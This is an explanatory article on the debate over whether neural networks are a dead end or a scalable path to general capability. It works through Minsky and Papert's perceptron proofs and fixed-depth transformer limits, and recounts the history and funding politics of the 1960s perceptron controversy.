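# Are neural networks a dead end or a scalable path? The dispute among AI researchers and the record of its predictions

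## What the two sides claim and what their words mean

A neural network is a computing system made of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training on examples sets the weights. Neural networks now recognise faces in photographs, translate between languages and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since the late 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about how far the method can go. Some expect it to reach general capability, the ability to do most of the mental work people do, including work they have not prepared for. Others expect some limit to stop it before then. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, described the struggle as decades old in Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) and added, "People on either side of it think the others are crazy."

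The dispute is hard to follow partly because both sides use ambiguous terms. People who call neural networks a dead end may mean any of at least five things, and people who believe in "scaling" may mean any of two or three.

### The same job done by rules and by a network

A simple spam filter might check only whether an email contains the word "prize" and whether the sender is in the user's address book. Symbolic AI is the approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Under this approach, a programmer writes a rule that blocks any email that contains "prize" and comes from a sender who is not in the address book. Anyone can read that rule, and it stays the same until a programmer changes it.

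A neural network for this job needs only one unit with two weights, one per fact. The unit adds up the weights of the facts that are true of a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Both weights start at zero. Training runs through messages that a person has labelled and changes the weights only after a mistake. Each weight that counted towards the total goes up by 1 if the unit let spam through, or down by 1 if it blocked a good message.

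Suppose the first message is from a stranger and mentions a prize. Its total is 0, so the unit mistakenly lets it through, and the weight for "prize" rises to 1. The next message is from a friend who mentions winning a prize. Its total is 1, so the unit mistakenly blocks it, and both weights drop, "prize" to 0 and "known sender" to −1. When the stranger's message comes again, it totals 0 and gets through, so "prize" goes back up to 1. The unit makes no more mistakes after that, because with weights of 1 and −1 the stranger's prize message totals 1, the friend's totals 0, and a message without the word totals 0 or −1. The unit now behaves exactly like the programmer's rule, but it stores only the two weights and the rule appears nowhere inside it.

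This is essentially how Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network from the late 1950s, learned. Today's networks have billions of weights and many layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next. Training such networks is called deep learning. With many layers, it is no longer obvious which weights caused a mistake, and backpropagation is the method for working this out.

The training loop has changed little. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe it in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a network with random weights makes predictions, a "loss function" measures how wrong they are, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights, and the process repeats. Engineers then test the network on examples they held back, to check that it has not merely memorised the training examples. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text. Given "the cat jumped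 on the", it has to predict the next word, which is already in the text, so nobody needs to label the examples.

In *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) distinguish two paradigms by what people design. People design the symbols and the rules of inference in the "logic-inspired" paradigm, but only the procedure that changes the connections using data in the "brain-inspired" one. Connectionism, which revived in the 1980s, extends the brain-inspired idea to psychology and holds that neural networks can model human thought.

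### Five claims behind "dead end"

The most severe claim, about representation, is that no setting of the weights would let a network do the job, however long it is trained. A mathematical proof can settle this. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved it in 1969 for certain problems and for networks with a single trained layer. Such a proof covers only the kind of network it describes, so adding a layer reopens the question.

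A claim about training is that good weights exist but no practical procedure will find them. It is harder to prove and easier to overturn, because one new training method can refute it. Browning and LeCun (2022), in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, describe the field's history as a series of such reversals. They write that critics kept announcing an insurmountable wall and that each one "proved a temporary hurdle"; backpropagation is their early example. LeCun is a party to the dispute, and past recoveries do not prove that the next obstacle will be overcome.

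Another objection is that training may work but need more data or computation than anyone can supply. This can be true in one decade and false in the next, since it depends on prices and on how much data exists. Champions of deep learning have raised it themselves. In the same lecture, the three laureates complained that learning from labelled examples needs too many labels. They also said that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for results, needs "far too many trials" in its common form, while people manage with much less experience. They presented these as things to improve. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and the best-known critic of deep learning, makes a commercial version of the objection. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that even if language models are becoming more reliable, they may not improve fast enough to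 justify the trillions going into them. He could be right about the investment without that being evidence about general capability.

Marcus's older and more basic claim is that neural networks need symbolic parts added to them. He told Axios in 2019 that a machine without common sense will never properly understand a story or tidy a cluttered home. He wanted to build in this background knowledge, partly by borrowing from symbolic AI. The result would be a hybrid system, which joins neural networks with explicit symbolic parts such as search, code or a proof checker. Few people now propose to drop the networks. Even Case and Danger, who built a puzzle-solving program with no neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026), do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

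The hybrid claim is unclear about what counts as an added part. For Browning and LeCun, the main question is whether people must hard-code symbol manipulation or whether a network can learn it. Marcus objected in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (Noema, 2022) that this confuses how a system arises with how it works. A network that learned to manipulate symbols could still be a hybrid in his sense. The two sides can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about who was right. Under Marcus's definition, nearly any success with symbols supports him, while under Browning and LeCun's, only a success that depends on hand-built parts does.

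The newest of the five is a criticism of language models only, not of neural networks in general. Yann LeCun is its leading advocate. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported in late November that he said training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. The computer scientist Louis Castricato also began to sense a dead end in his eighth year of research on language models, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

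Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't affect the others. Backpropagation answered an objection about training but did not make computers any cheaper. If a language model solves a hard problem with the help of a proof checker, that is evidence against the claim that language models are useless for reasoning, but it fits the claim that they need symbolic help. Anyone who thinks only language models are a dead end has to believe that other neural networks can overcome the problems of representation, training and cost.

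### Strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Scaling means improving a network by adding computation, data or weights while keeping the basic method. The scaling hypothesis is that scaling known methods is enough, or nearly enough, for general capability. Gwern Branwen set it out in the influential essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

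The strong form of the hypothesis is that known methods suffice. Branwen wrote that once researchers have a network design that works across many kinds of task, they can simply train larger and larger versions. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it eventually becomes the easiest way for the network to do well on so much varied data. The weak form is that scaling is necessary and that new ideas will come along with it. Branwen attributed a version of this to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he said expected to rebuild the mammalian brain module by module. Each module would be very large and improve with scale, but researchers would have to invent it first. A believer in the strong form would buy the biggest computer available and train one model on it, while a believer in the weak form would spend more on the search for algorithms.

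The weak form of the hypothesis overlaps with the critics' position. When the three laureates gave a joint interview to Communications of the ACM, one of them praised deep learning because it improves automatically with more data and a faster computer. LeCun agreed, then added, "We need new paradigms." A believer in the weak hypothesis could have said the same, but would disagree with LeCun about how big the missing idea is and whether people who keep improving language models are likely to come across it.

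The strong form is also somewhat vague, because "known methods" can be read narrowly or broadly. Developers now usually follow text prediction with further training, including reinforcement learning. A critic can call that the new idea that scaling lacked. A supporter can answer that reinforcement learning was decades old, and that in 2020 Branwen had already imagined a much larger network, trained on text, video and more, as the core of a reinforcement-learning agent with thousands of tasks.

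Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also use the words "weak" and "strong", but with different meanings. Their weak hypothesis is only that a network's error on new examples falls along a regular curve as computation grows, which most researchers call a scaling law. Their strong hypothesis is that unexpected new abilities appear as the error falls. A person could accept the weak hypothesis and still think that scaling will not come close to producing general capability.

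### Who has stood where

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts describe networks of idealised neurons in the language of formal logic. |
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron. |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of such networks. |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation. |
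| 1988 | Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argue that thought requires the manipulation of symbols and that connectionism does not explain it. |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a many-layered network, far outperforms other systems at recognising images. |
| 2019 | Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and LeCun receive the Turing Award for deep learning. Marcus and Ernest Davis publish *Rebooting AI*, on where it falls short. |
| 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3, and Branwen sets out the scaling hypothesis. |
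| 2022 | Browning and LeCun debate Marcus in the magazine Noema. |
| November 2025 | LeCun tells Mark Zuckerberg that he is leaving Meta, as Dina reports. |
| December 2026 | LeCun still rejects text alone as the route to human-level AI, and Marcus still doubts that language models are reliable enough to pay. |

LeCun's career shows why researchers can't be sorted into "believers" and "sceptics". In the late 1980s he built the convolutional network, a design for images that still runs in phone cameras and medical scanners, and he later spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left to found AMI, with a reported $1 billion in funding, to build "world models", which are also neural networks and are meant to grasp the physical world as a child or an animal does. In a 2022 essay quoted in Noema's *Cognizant Machines*, he and Browning wrote that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA "show the potential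 of this approach", but they denied that scaling alone could produce human-like intelligence. Marcus, writing in Noema, called LeCun's willingness to give symbols a role "a monumental concession", but it was smaller than that, since LeCun still expected networks to learn the symbols for themselves.

Branwen moved in the opposite direction. In the 2000s, the scaling advocates' case looked to him like numerology, but after GPT-3 he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right". Bengio fits neither camp well. Marcus, in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, quotes him as wanting to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning and to learning about causes. In 2019 Bengio was also telling young researchers not to accept the laureates' words without question.

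### What makes a prediction checkable

Because these terms are so loose, a forecast can be scored only if it gives a date, a threshold, and a named system or method. Many well-known forecasts lack at least one of these. Marcus, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), recalls a 2015 Guardian report that Google was on the verge of algorithms with a capacity for logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. "On the verge" is not a date, and the report set no test for logic or flirtation. Domingos's guess in 2019 that deep learning alone could drive another twenty years of advances has a method and a rough date, 2039, but no threshold, so even slow, small improvements would make it true.

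LeCun's statement about text specifies a method and a rough threshold, "human-level", but "never" sets no deadline. One counterexample could refute the statement, but it can't be confirmed however many years pass without one. It applies only to systems trained on text alone, so a system that also learned from pictures could succeed without contradicting it.

Branwen came closer to a testable forecast in 2020, when he calculated that GPT-3's loss of about 1.73 would fall to about 1.24 if someone used roughly a thousand times as much computation and the measured curve held. But in his own question-and-answer passage, he answered "I don't know" when asked what a network with that loss would be able to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see the same gap in the whole debate, because people can test whether the error keeps falling but can't test a promise of new abilities until somebody says which abilities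 and when. A forecast that no network trained only on text will reach 90 per cent on a particular exam before 1 January 2030 specifies the type of network, the score and the date, so either side could mark it right or wrong on that day.

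## What a single-layer network cannot compute

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved the best-known limits on what a neural network can represent. Researchers have argued ever since about whether similar limits apply to networks with more than one trained layer.

### Exclusive-or

The spam filter described earlier was a threshold unit. Such a unit outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, w1 and w2 are their weights, and b is a constant, which was zero in the spam filter.

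Now suppose that a bank always writes from its own address and always quotes the customer's account number, while ordinary mail does neither. A message with only one of these features is suspicious, and the filter should block it. To do this, the filter must compute exclusive-or, the logical relation that holds when exactly one of two things is true. A unit that computed it would have to meet four conditions, one for each combination of the two features.

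| From the bank's address (x1) | Quotes the account number (x2) | Output wanted | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the conditions for the two suspicious messages gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, while adding those for the two harmless ones gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no values of w1, w2 and b can satisfy all four conditions, however long the unit is trained. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives a version of this proof and notes that even the best possible unit gets one of the four cases wrong.

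Adding a term for the product of the inputs removes the problem. The expression x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows of the table, so a unit that fires when the total exceeds ½ gets every case right. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) derives the expression by writing "one but not the other" as x1·(1 − x2) + (1 − x1)·x2. The product x1·x2 equals 1 only when both inputs do, and a second threshold unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1.5 can compute it. Engineers call a unit like this, placed between the inputs and the output, a hidden unit.

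### Order: how many points a hidden unit may use

The machine in *Perceptrons* has hidden units and can easily compute exclusive-or, though popular retellings often reduce the book to that problem. Its input is an image made of black and white points. Each hidden unit detects whether the image has some property, and the output unit takes a weighted vote. The designer fixes the hidden units in advance, often at random, and training changes only the weights of the vote, so the machine has a single trained layer.

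Minsky and Papert limited the number of points that any hidden unit may depend on, because otherwise one unit could compute the whole answer and there would be nothing to prove. They called this number the order of the perceptron. The order of a task is the smallest order a perceptron needs to compute it. Exclusive-or has order 2 because it needs a unit that depends on both points.

The order a task requires often differs from what intuition suggests. A figure is not convex (it has a dent or a hole) exactly when a white point lies on a straight line between two black ones, so checking points three at a time is enough, however large the image. Recognising the outline of a complete circle takes only order 4, according to Liu. Recognising an image that consists of one horizontal line across it takes order 2, but if the image may also contain other shapes, no fixed order is enough for every image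 size.

### Parity for four points

Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of points. It is 1 if an odd number of them are black. Its order equals the number of points, so at least one hidden unit must depend on every point in the image. The proof, which Liu sets out, begins by replacing each hidden unit with products of points, as in the exclusive-or example. A unit that depends on k points can be replaced with products of at most k points.

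Shuffling the points doesn't change whether the number of black ones is odd, so if some set of weights works, its average over every possible shuffle also works. After averaging, all products of the same size have the same weight, and the total vote depends only on t, the number of black points. There are t single black points, t(t − 1)/2 black pairs and so on, which makes the total a polynomial in t whose degree is at most the size of the largest product. With n points, the correct answer alternates between 0 and 1 as t rises from 0 to n, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial can't cross a level more times than its degree, so the largest product must include all n points.

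For four points, the network computes parity with weights of 1 for single points, −2 for products of pairs, 4 for products of triples and −8 for the product of all four, with the threshold again at ½.

| Black points | Singles | Pairs | Triples | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −12 | 16 | −8 | 0 |

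Without the product of all four, the last total would be 8. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the total would still be a cubic, which can cross the threshold at most three times.

The doubling of the weights is also unavoidable. If the total has to be at least 1 for odd counts and at most 0 for even ones, and A0, A1, A2 and A3 are the totals with zero to three black points, then the weight on triples is (A3 − A2) + 2(A1 − A2) + (A1 − A0). Each bracket is at least 1, so the weight is at least 4. By the same argument, the weight is at least 8 for products of four points and at least 2 to the power M for products of M + 1 points. An image of 10 by 10 points would need a weight above 6 × 10²⁹.

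This result weakened the main argument for the perceptron, a theorem that its training rule always finds correct weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a machine with finitely many settings could also find them by trying every setting, so the important question was how long training took. For parity on n points, Liu puts the minimum at 2ⁿ/n corrections when the weights start at zero. Minsky and Papert also objected that for some tasks, storing the weights takes more memory than storing a plain list of all the figures to be recognised, and they doubted that such a machine had abstracted anything.

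### Connectedness

A figure is connected if all its black points form one piece. The first case is a network whose hidden units each receive input from only a small patch of the image. The test figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short upright stroke at each end. Each stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. The figure is connected if the two strokes join different pairs of bars; otherwise, the third bar is a separate piece.

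No patch covers both ends, so moving the left stroke changes the total vote by the same amount wherever the right stroke is. If both strokes start at the top, moving either one down connects the figure, so each move alone must raise the total above the threshold. Moving both raises the total even further, so the machine wrongly accepts a figure that is in two pieces. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the positions of the strokes as x1 and x2.

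A perceptron whose hidden units each read a fixed number of points cannot tell whether a figure is connected on images of every size, even if those points can be anywhere in the image. Liu reports a theorem that, among properties unchanged by stretching and bending, such a perceptron can compute only those that depend solely on the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. A solid disc has an Euler number of 1, and so does a disc beside a ring, which has two pieces and one hole. The perceptron therefore cannot use any property of this kind to tell the two images apart, although only the single disc is connected.

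The order needed to tell whether a figure is connected also grows with the image. On a grid 2m + 1 rows high and 4m² points wide, with every odd-numbered row black, the figure is connected exactly when each of the m rows in between has at least one black point. A crossing count like the one for parity shows that this requires order m or more. The grid has roughly 8m³ points, so the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. For an image of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, Minsky and Papert calculated that hidden units would each have to take in many hundreds of points.

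### What they proved and what they guessed

A network whose hidden units are threshold units connected to every point is not covered by these theorems, and it computes parity for n points with only n hidden units. Every connection from a point has weight 1. The first hidden unit fires if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit gives the hidden units alternating weights of +1 and −1. With three black points, the first three units fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The order is still n, as the theorem requires, but this network doesn't need the enormous weights that came from building parity out of products.

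A hidden layer makes some combinations of tasks as easy as the tasks themselves. Testing whether region A of an image has more black points than region C is a task of order 1, and so is testing whether region B has more than C. Minsky and Papert proved that the order needed to test both at once grows without limit as the image grows. Two hidden threshold units can each test one condition, and the output unit then fires only if both are true.

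Minsky and Papert knew of these machines and called them Gamba perceptrons. Their final chapter, which Liu quotes, divides many-layered networks without loops into two kinds. If every unit may connect to only k units in the layer below, a second layer reaches at most k² points and a third at most k³, so the order stays bounded and the earlier limits still apply. Without this restriction, the network can compute anything, since one could build an entire computer out of threshold units. They saw nothing interesting left to prove about such a general machine.

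Minsky and Papert had no theorem that more layers were useless. They offered only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment. In the next sentence, which Quotewise reproduces, they allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for many layers. They were less guarded in a 1971 report to their funders, which said they believed a Gamba machine could do little more than a low-order perceptron. The parity network above is a counterexample to that belief.

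O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls the remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was certainly a bad guide to where research should go. Many readers treated it as one of the book's theorems, and critics of the book have long blamed the remark for the loss of funding that followed.

In a 1970 review, H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected to the book's choice of target. *Minsky & Papert's “Perceptrons”* (2017) quotes him praising Minsky and Papert's "mathematical virtuosity" but calling their title "seriously misleading", because they used the word "perceptron" for a restricted subset of a much larger class. Rosenblatt's group had also studied deeper machines. *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons* (Kesten, 1963) extended an analysis that Block, Bruce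 Knight and Rosenblatt had published the year before.

Block was right that a single trained layer did not define the perceptron, but Minsky and Papert had not made up a weak version to criticize. They list several families of perceptron and identify the one with random hidden units of limited order as the form that Rosenblatt's group had studied most. Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron with unlimited hidden units can solve any classification problem. Minsky and Papert accepted this in principle but replied that the number of units would be astronomical.

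Minsky and Papert's broader criticism was an early argument against scaling, and it rested on reports of experiments as well as on theorems. They reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and that the machines did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly as the problems got harder. They added that building a larger machine or running it for longer seldom helped much.

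### The 1988 epilogue and universal approximation

When neural network research revived in the 1980s, networks had hidden units that could be trained by backpropagation. These units were usually connected to every input, so the limit on order no longer applied. Minsky and Papert nevertheless reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with an epilogue judging that little of significance had changed since 1969. They maintained that networks still could not compute connectedness, and predicted that any single, uniform network would fail on large problems. They thought a mind consists of many small machines that work in different ways, and that some of these machines could be perceptrons.

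Within a year, George Cybenko published a universal approximation theorem, as did Kurt Hornik with two colleagues. Both theorems cover networks with a hidden layer of unlimited width. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt (1990) explained the Hornik group's result for non-specialists. In the version he describes, for practically any function and any margin of error, however small, there is a network whose output differs from the function by more than that margin only with a probability smaller than the margin, so large errors are possible but rare.

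For networks with a hidden layer, the theorems refuted the most severe dead-end claim, that no setting of the weights would work. They left open how many hidden units a given task requires. A network can compute parity for 20 points with the 20 counting units described above, or with one hidden unit for each of the 524,288 patterns that have an odd number of black points, which amounts to a lookup table. The theorems don't show whether a given task can be done by a network as small as the counting network, or how to find the weights, so the objections about training and computing resources remained.

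The epilogue's prediction about uniform networks concerned their size and the computation they would need, so universal approximation did not refute it. In his *Foreword* to a later reissue of *Perceptrons*, the deep-learning researcher Bottou (2017) treats the book as leaving questions unresolved. He thought deep learning probably still lacked whatever Minsky and Papert had understood.

### Serial problems and fixed depth

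The contrast *Perceptrons* draws between parallel and serial computation is still interesting. People usually cannot see at a glance whether a tangled figure, like the one on the book's cover, is connected, so they have to trace it. Minsky and Papert designed a simple robot that also traces the figure, moving from point to point. It never has to remember more than two locations, and it eventually halts with the right answer. In their paper *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, they had supposed that a parallel machine could gain little on this task unless it used far more resources, for instance to examine every possible dividing curve at once. They called connectedness inherently serial.

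That claim is too strong by today's definition. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) classifies problems by the threshold circuits that can solve them. These circuits are layered networks of logic gates, some of which take a majority vote, so they closely resemble multilayer perceptrons. A problem is parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, and inherently serial otherwise.

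Connectedness is parallel under this definition. The first round links every pair of black points that touch. Each later round links any two points that are both linked to a third, which finds connections of up to two steps, then four, then eight and so on. An image of 100 by 100 points needs at most fourteen rounds. But each round may have to check about a trillion combinations of three points, so Minsky and Papert were right that connectedness takes a lot of computation. Because the number of rounds grows with the image, a network with a fixed number of layers can use this method only up to a certain image size.

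Modern language models have a fixed number of layers. Most are transformers, which process all the words of their input in parallel, and a longer input does not add layers. Liu and colleagues collect results showing that transformers of fixed depth, with limited numerical precision and manageable width, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth can solve. Parity is in this class because the counting network solves it, but problems that require long chains of dependent steps probably are not. Finding the output of a large logic circuit, for example, generally means working through it gate by gate, since each gate needs the results of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues put the simulation of colliding particles and many mathematical word problems in the same group. They call fixed-depth transformers "provably incapable" of solving these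 problems in general, but this rests on the widely held assumption, which they state, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no efficient parallel ones.

The limit applies to a single pass through the network, and a language model makes one pass for every word (or part of a word) that it produces. Each new word joins the input for the next pass. A model that must evaluate a circuit of a thousand gates and answer immediately has to fit all thousand into its fixed stack of layers. If it writes down the value of each gate in turn, each pass only has to compute one gate from values already written. The serial computation then grows with the length of the text, and with enough written steps the model can solve problems outside TC⁰. The fixed-depth results alone therefore don't limit what today's reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer, can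 compute over many passes.

What a system can compute also depends on what it carries from one pass to the next. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and clean it up over many passes. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network inside is limited to TC⁰, the whole system stays within TC⁰ even with infinitely many passes. Their proof assumes a well-trained network that estimates the noise in the standard way, and an answer whose complexity does not grow with the problem.

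The experiments they cite fit the theory. Aggarwal and Welleck found that longer chains of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter ones on mathematics problems when both used the same total number of words. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains from voting levelled off on PhD-level science questions, while longer reasoning kept helping until the model ran out of room for text. These results cannot establish that a particular question is inherently serial, because the theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and many everyday cases have shortcuts or good approximate answers.

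Written steps also take time, and adding processors does little to shorten it. Liu and colleagues compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work. Extra processors can solve the easy puzzles at the same time, but each entry in the hard one depends on those before it. They argue that developers will need faster processors for such problems, as well as more of them.

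## How the first dispute was closed and reopened

Minsky and Papert's theorems covered only networks with a single trained layer, but for more than a decade most AI researchers in the United States behaved as if the theorems had ruled out all neural networks. In 1989 the sociologist Mikel Olazaran travelled there to ask the people involved how this had happened. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes how the dispute grew after a press conference made the perceptron famous.

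### The Navy's announcement

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a $2 million computer. The simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt himself predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and said that instant translation of speech was one further, difficult step away.

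The experiment gave little support to any of this. The perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped, and squares on the left overlap with other squares on the left. The perceptron could not have sorted triangles and squares of similar size by shape if Rosenblatt had scattered them over both sides.

Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR and appeared beside Rosenblatt that day, defended the publicity in an interview with Olazaran. He said a government office needs press releases because the public has a right to know what it is doing and good publicity brings more support. Rosenblatt's employer, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, also welcomed the attention. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained about an Oklahoma headline that announced a Frankenstein monster. But he had encouraged them, and in 1959 he wrote that the perceptron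 was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

Rosenblatt was far more careful in his technical work. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including how to train the connections in the earlier layers of a network. It names the separation of a figure from its background as one of the two "most baffling impediments" to progress. Minsky and Papert published their theorems on connectedness, a closely related problem, seven years later. But many of Rosenblatt's critics remembered the newspaper accounts of his work, and one scientist told the historian Pamela McCorduck that he was "a press agent's dream".

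### The contest for money

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the Bronx High School of Science together, and people in computing remembered their quarrels at conferences as "great spectator sport". Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before he gave them up, and Charles Rosen, who led a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), suspected that Minsky resented seeing somebody else become famous in the field. Rosen was on the losing side, so his guess deserves little weight. Minsky and Papert's own statements about their motives are better evidence.

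Minsky told Olazaran that the network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the existing ones were going nowhere, and that he and Papert then set out to determine what such machines could do. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits to "some hostility" behind the research. He says they were driven partly by seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts at practical applications. But he maintains that their main reasons were intellectual, and that they wanted to find out what networks were good for instead of asking whether they were good.

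The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) supplied about 75 per cent of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to an estimate cited by Olazaran. ARPA concentrated its grants on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where the leading symbolic researchers worked. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, said it could offer Rosenblatt around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions.

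The grants also paid for computers, which were scarce. Rosen's group at SRI had no computer for simulations until 1964, very late in its project. Symbolic researchers at the favoured centres could test their ideas on some of the best machines in the country, and their students learned to do the same.

They also controlled what newcomers read. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the most important early collection of AI papers in 1963, left out neural networks because they found progress there "barely discernible". Their judgement of the results was defensible, but it meant that students who learned AI from the collection met neural networks only as a school its editors had rejected.

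### Rosenblatt's last years

Rosenblatt was in a poor position to win large military grants. Yovits recalled that Rosenblatt had joined some kind of peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. Denicoff thought the bigger problem was that Rosenblatt offered traditional science when sponsors wanted applications. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out.

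Federal spending on research grew more slowly from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the defence budget for 1970 restricted the Pentagon to research with direct military relevance. Richard O'Brien, the head of biological sciences at Cornell University, where Rosenblatt then worked, said that his grants had once totalled hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and had "melted like summer snow".

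Rosenblatt kept building perceptrons anyway. The hardware for his last ones was in a large room at Cornell, and he was planning another called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a short story by Saki. He wanted the machine to see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak and identify it aloud. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

### Olazaran's explanation

Sociologists of science such as Harry Collins and Bruno Latour had studied how scientific controversies end, and Olazaran applied their ideas to the perceptron dispute. He argues that the evidence could be read in several ways and that institutions determined which reading prevailed.

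Parity is his clearest example. Minsky and Papert criticized perceptrons for struggling to tell whether an image has an odd number of black points, which an ordinary computer can easily check. Block, Rosenblatt's colleague, replied that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so this shared weakness did not trouble him. Both sides accepted the theorem, but it could not settle whether AI should imitate human perception or outperform it.

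The evidence about many-layered networks was even less conclusive. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be sterile, while Block hoped it would be fruitful. By 1969, though, the symbolic researchers had ARPA's support, the best computers and a growing number of students. Of the three main neural network groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on networks and had any reason to answer Minsky and Papert.

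In 1976, when nobody was defending neural networks, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. By then, a result about single-layer networks had come to be treated as a verdict on all neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this official reading to the way symbolic AI became established and legitimised, with its own system for allocating resources and its own authority structure.

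Papert agrees that the field overextended the result. He blames a culture in which researchers looked for one universal mechanism of intelligence and sponsors liked to hear that their money would bring benefits beyond the immediate product. This culture, he writes, made AI almost bound to treat a study of what one mechanism could and couldn't do as proof that all neural networks were bad. Few people checked the book, which probably contributed to the misreading. In 1994 Minsky joked that it was like the *Necronomicon*, a fictional book of magic, in that people often cited it but never read it. Liu's *Reading Perceptrons* opens with this remark.

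### Liu's explanation, and how to test the two

Liu argues that the book got the credit for a collapse that was already under way. In Liu's account, neural networks failed in the 1960s because nobody could make them work at a larger scale, and most researchers had left by 1969.

Olazaran's own interviews support much of this. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had built a network called Madaline and wanted to train more than one layer of it. Widrow said they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The same learning rule worked very well in antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal, and Widrow moved to that work around 1965. Other engineers later used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

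At SRI, Nils Nilsson wrote in 1965 that nobody had an efficient way to train all the layers of a network. The group was also running out of money. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen needed up to two years to win ARPA's support for the robot, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew his group had worked on them.

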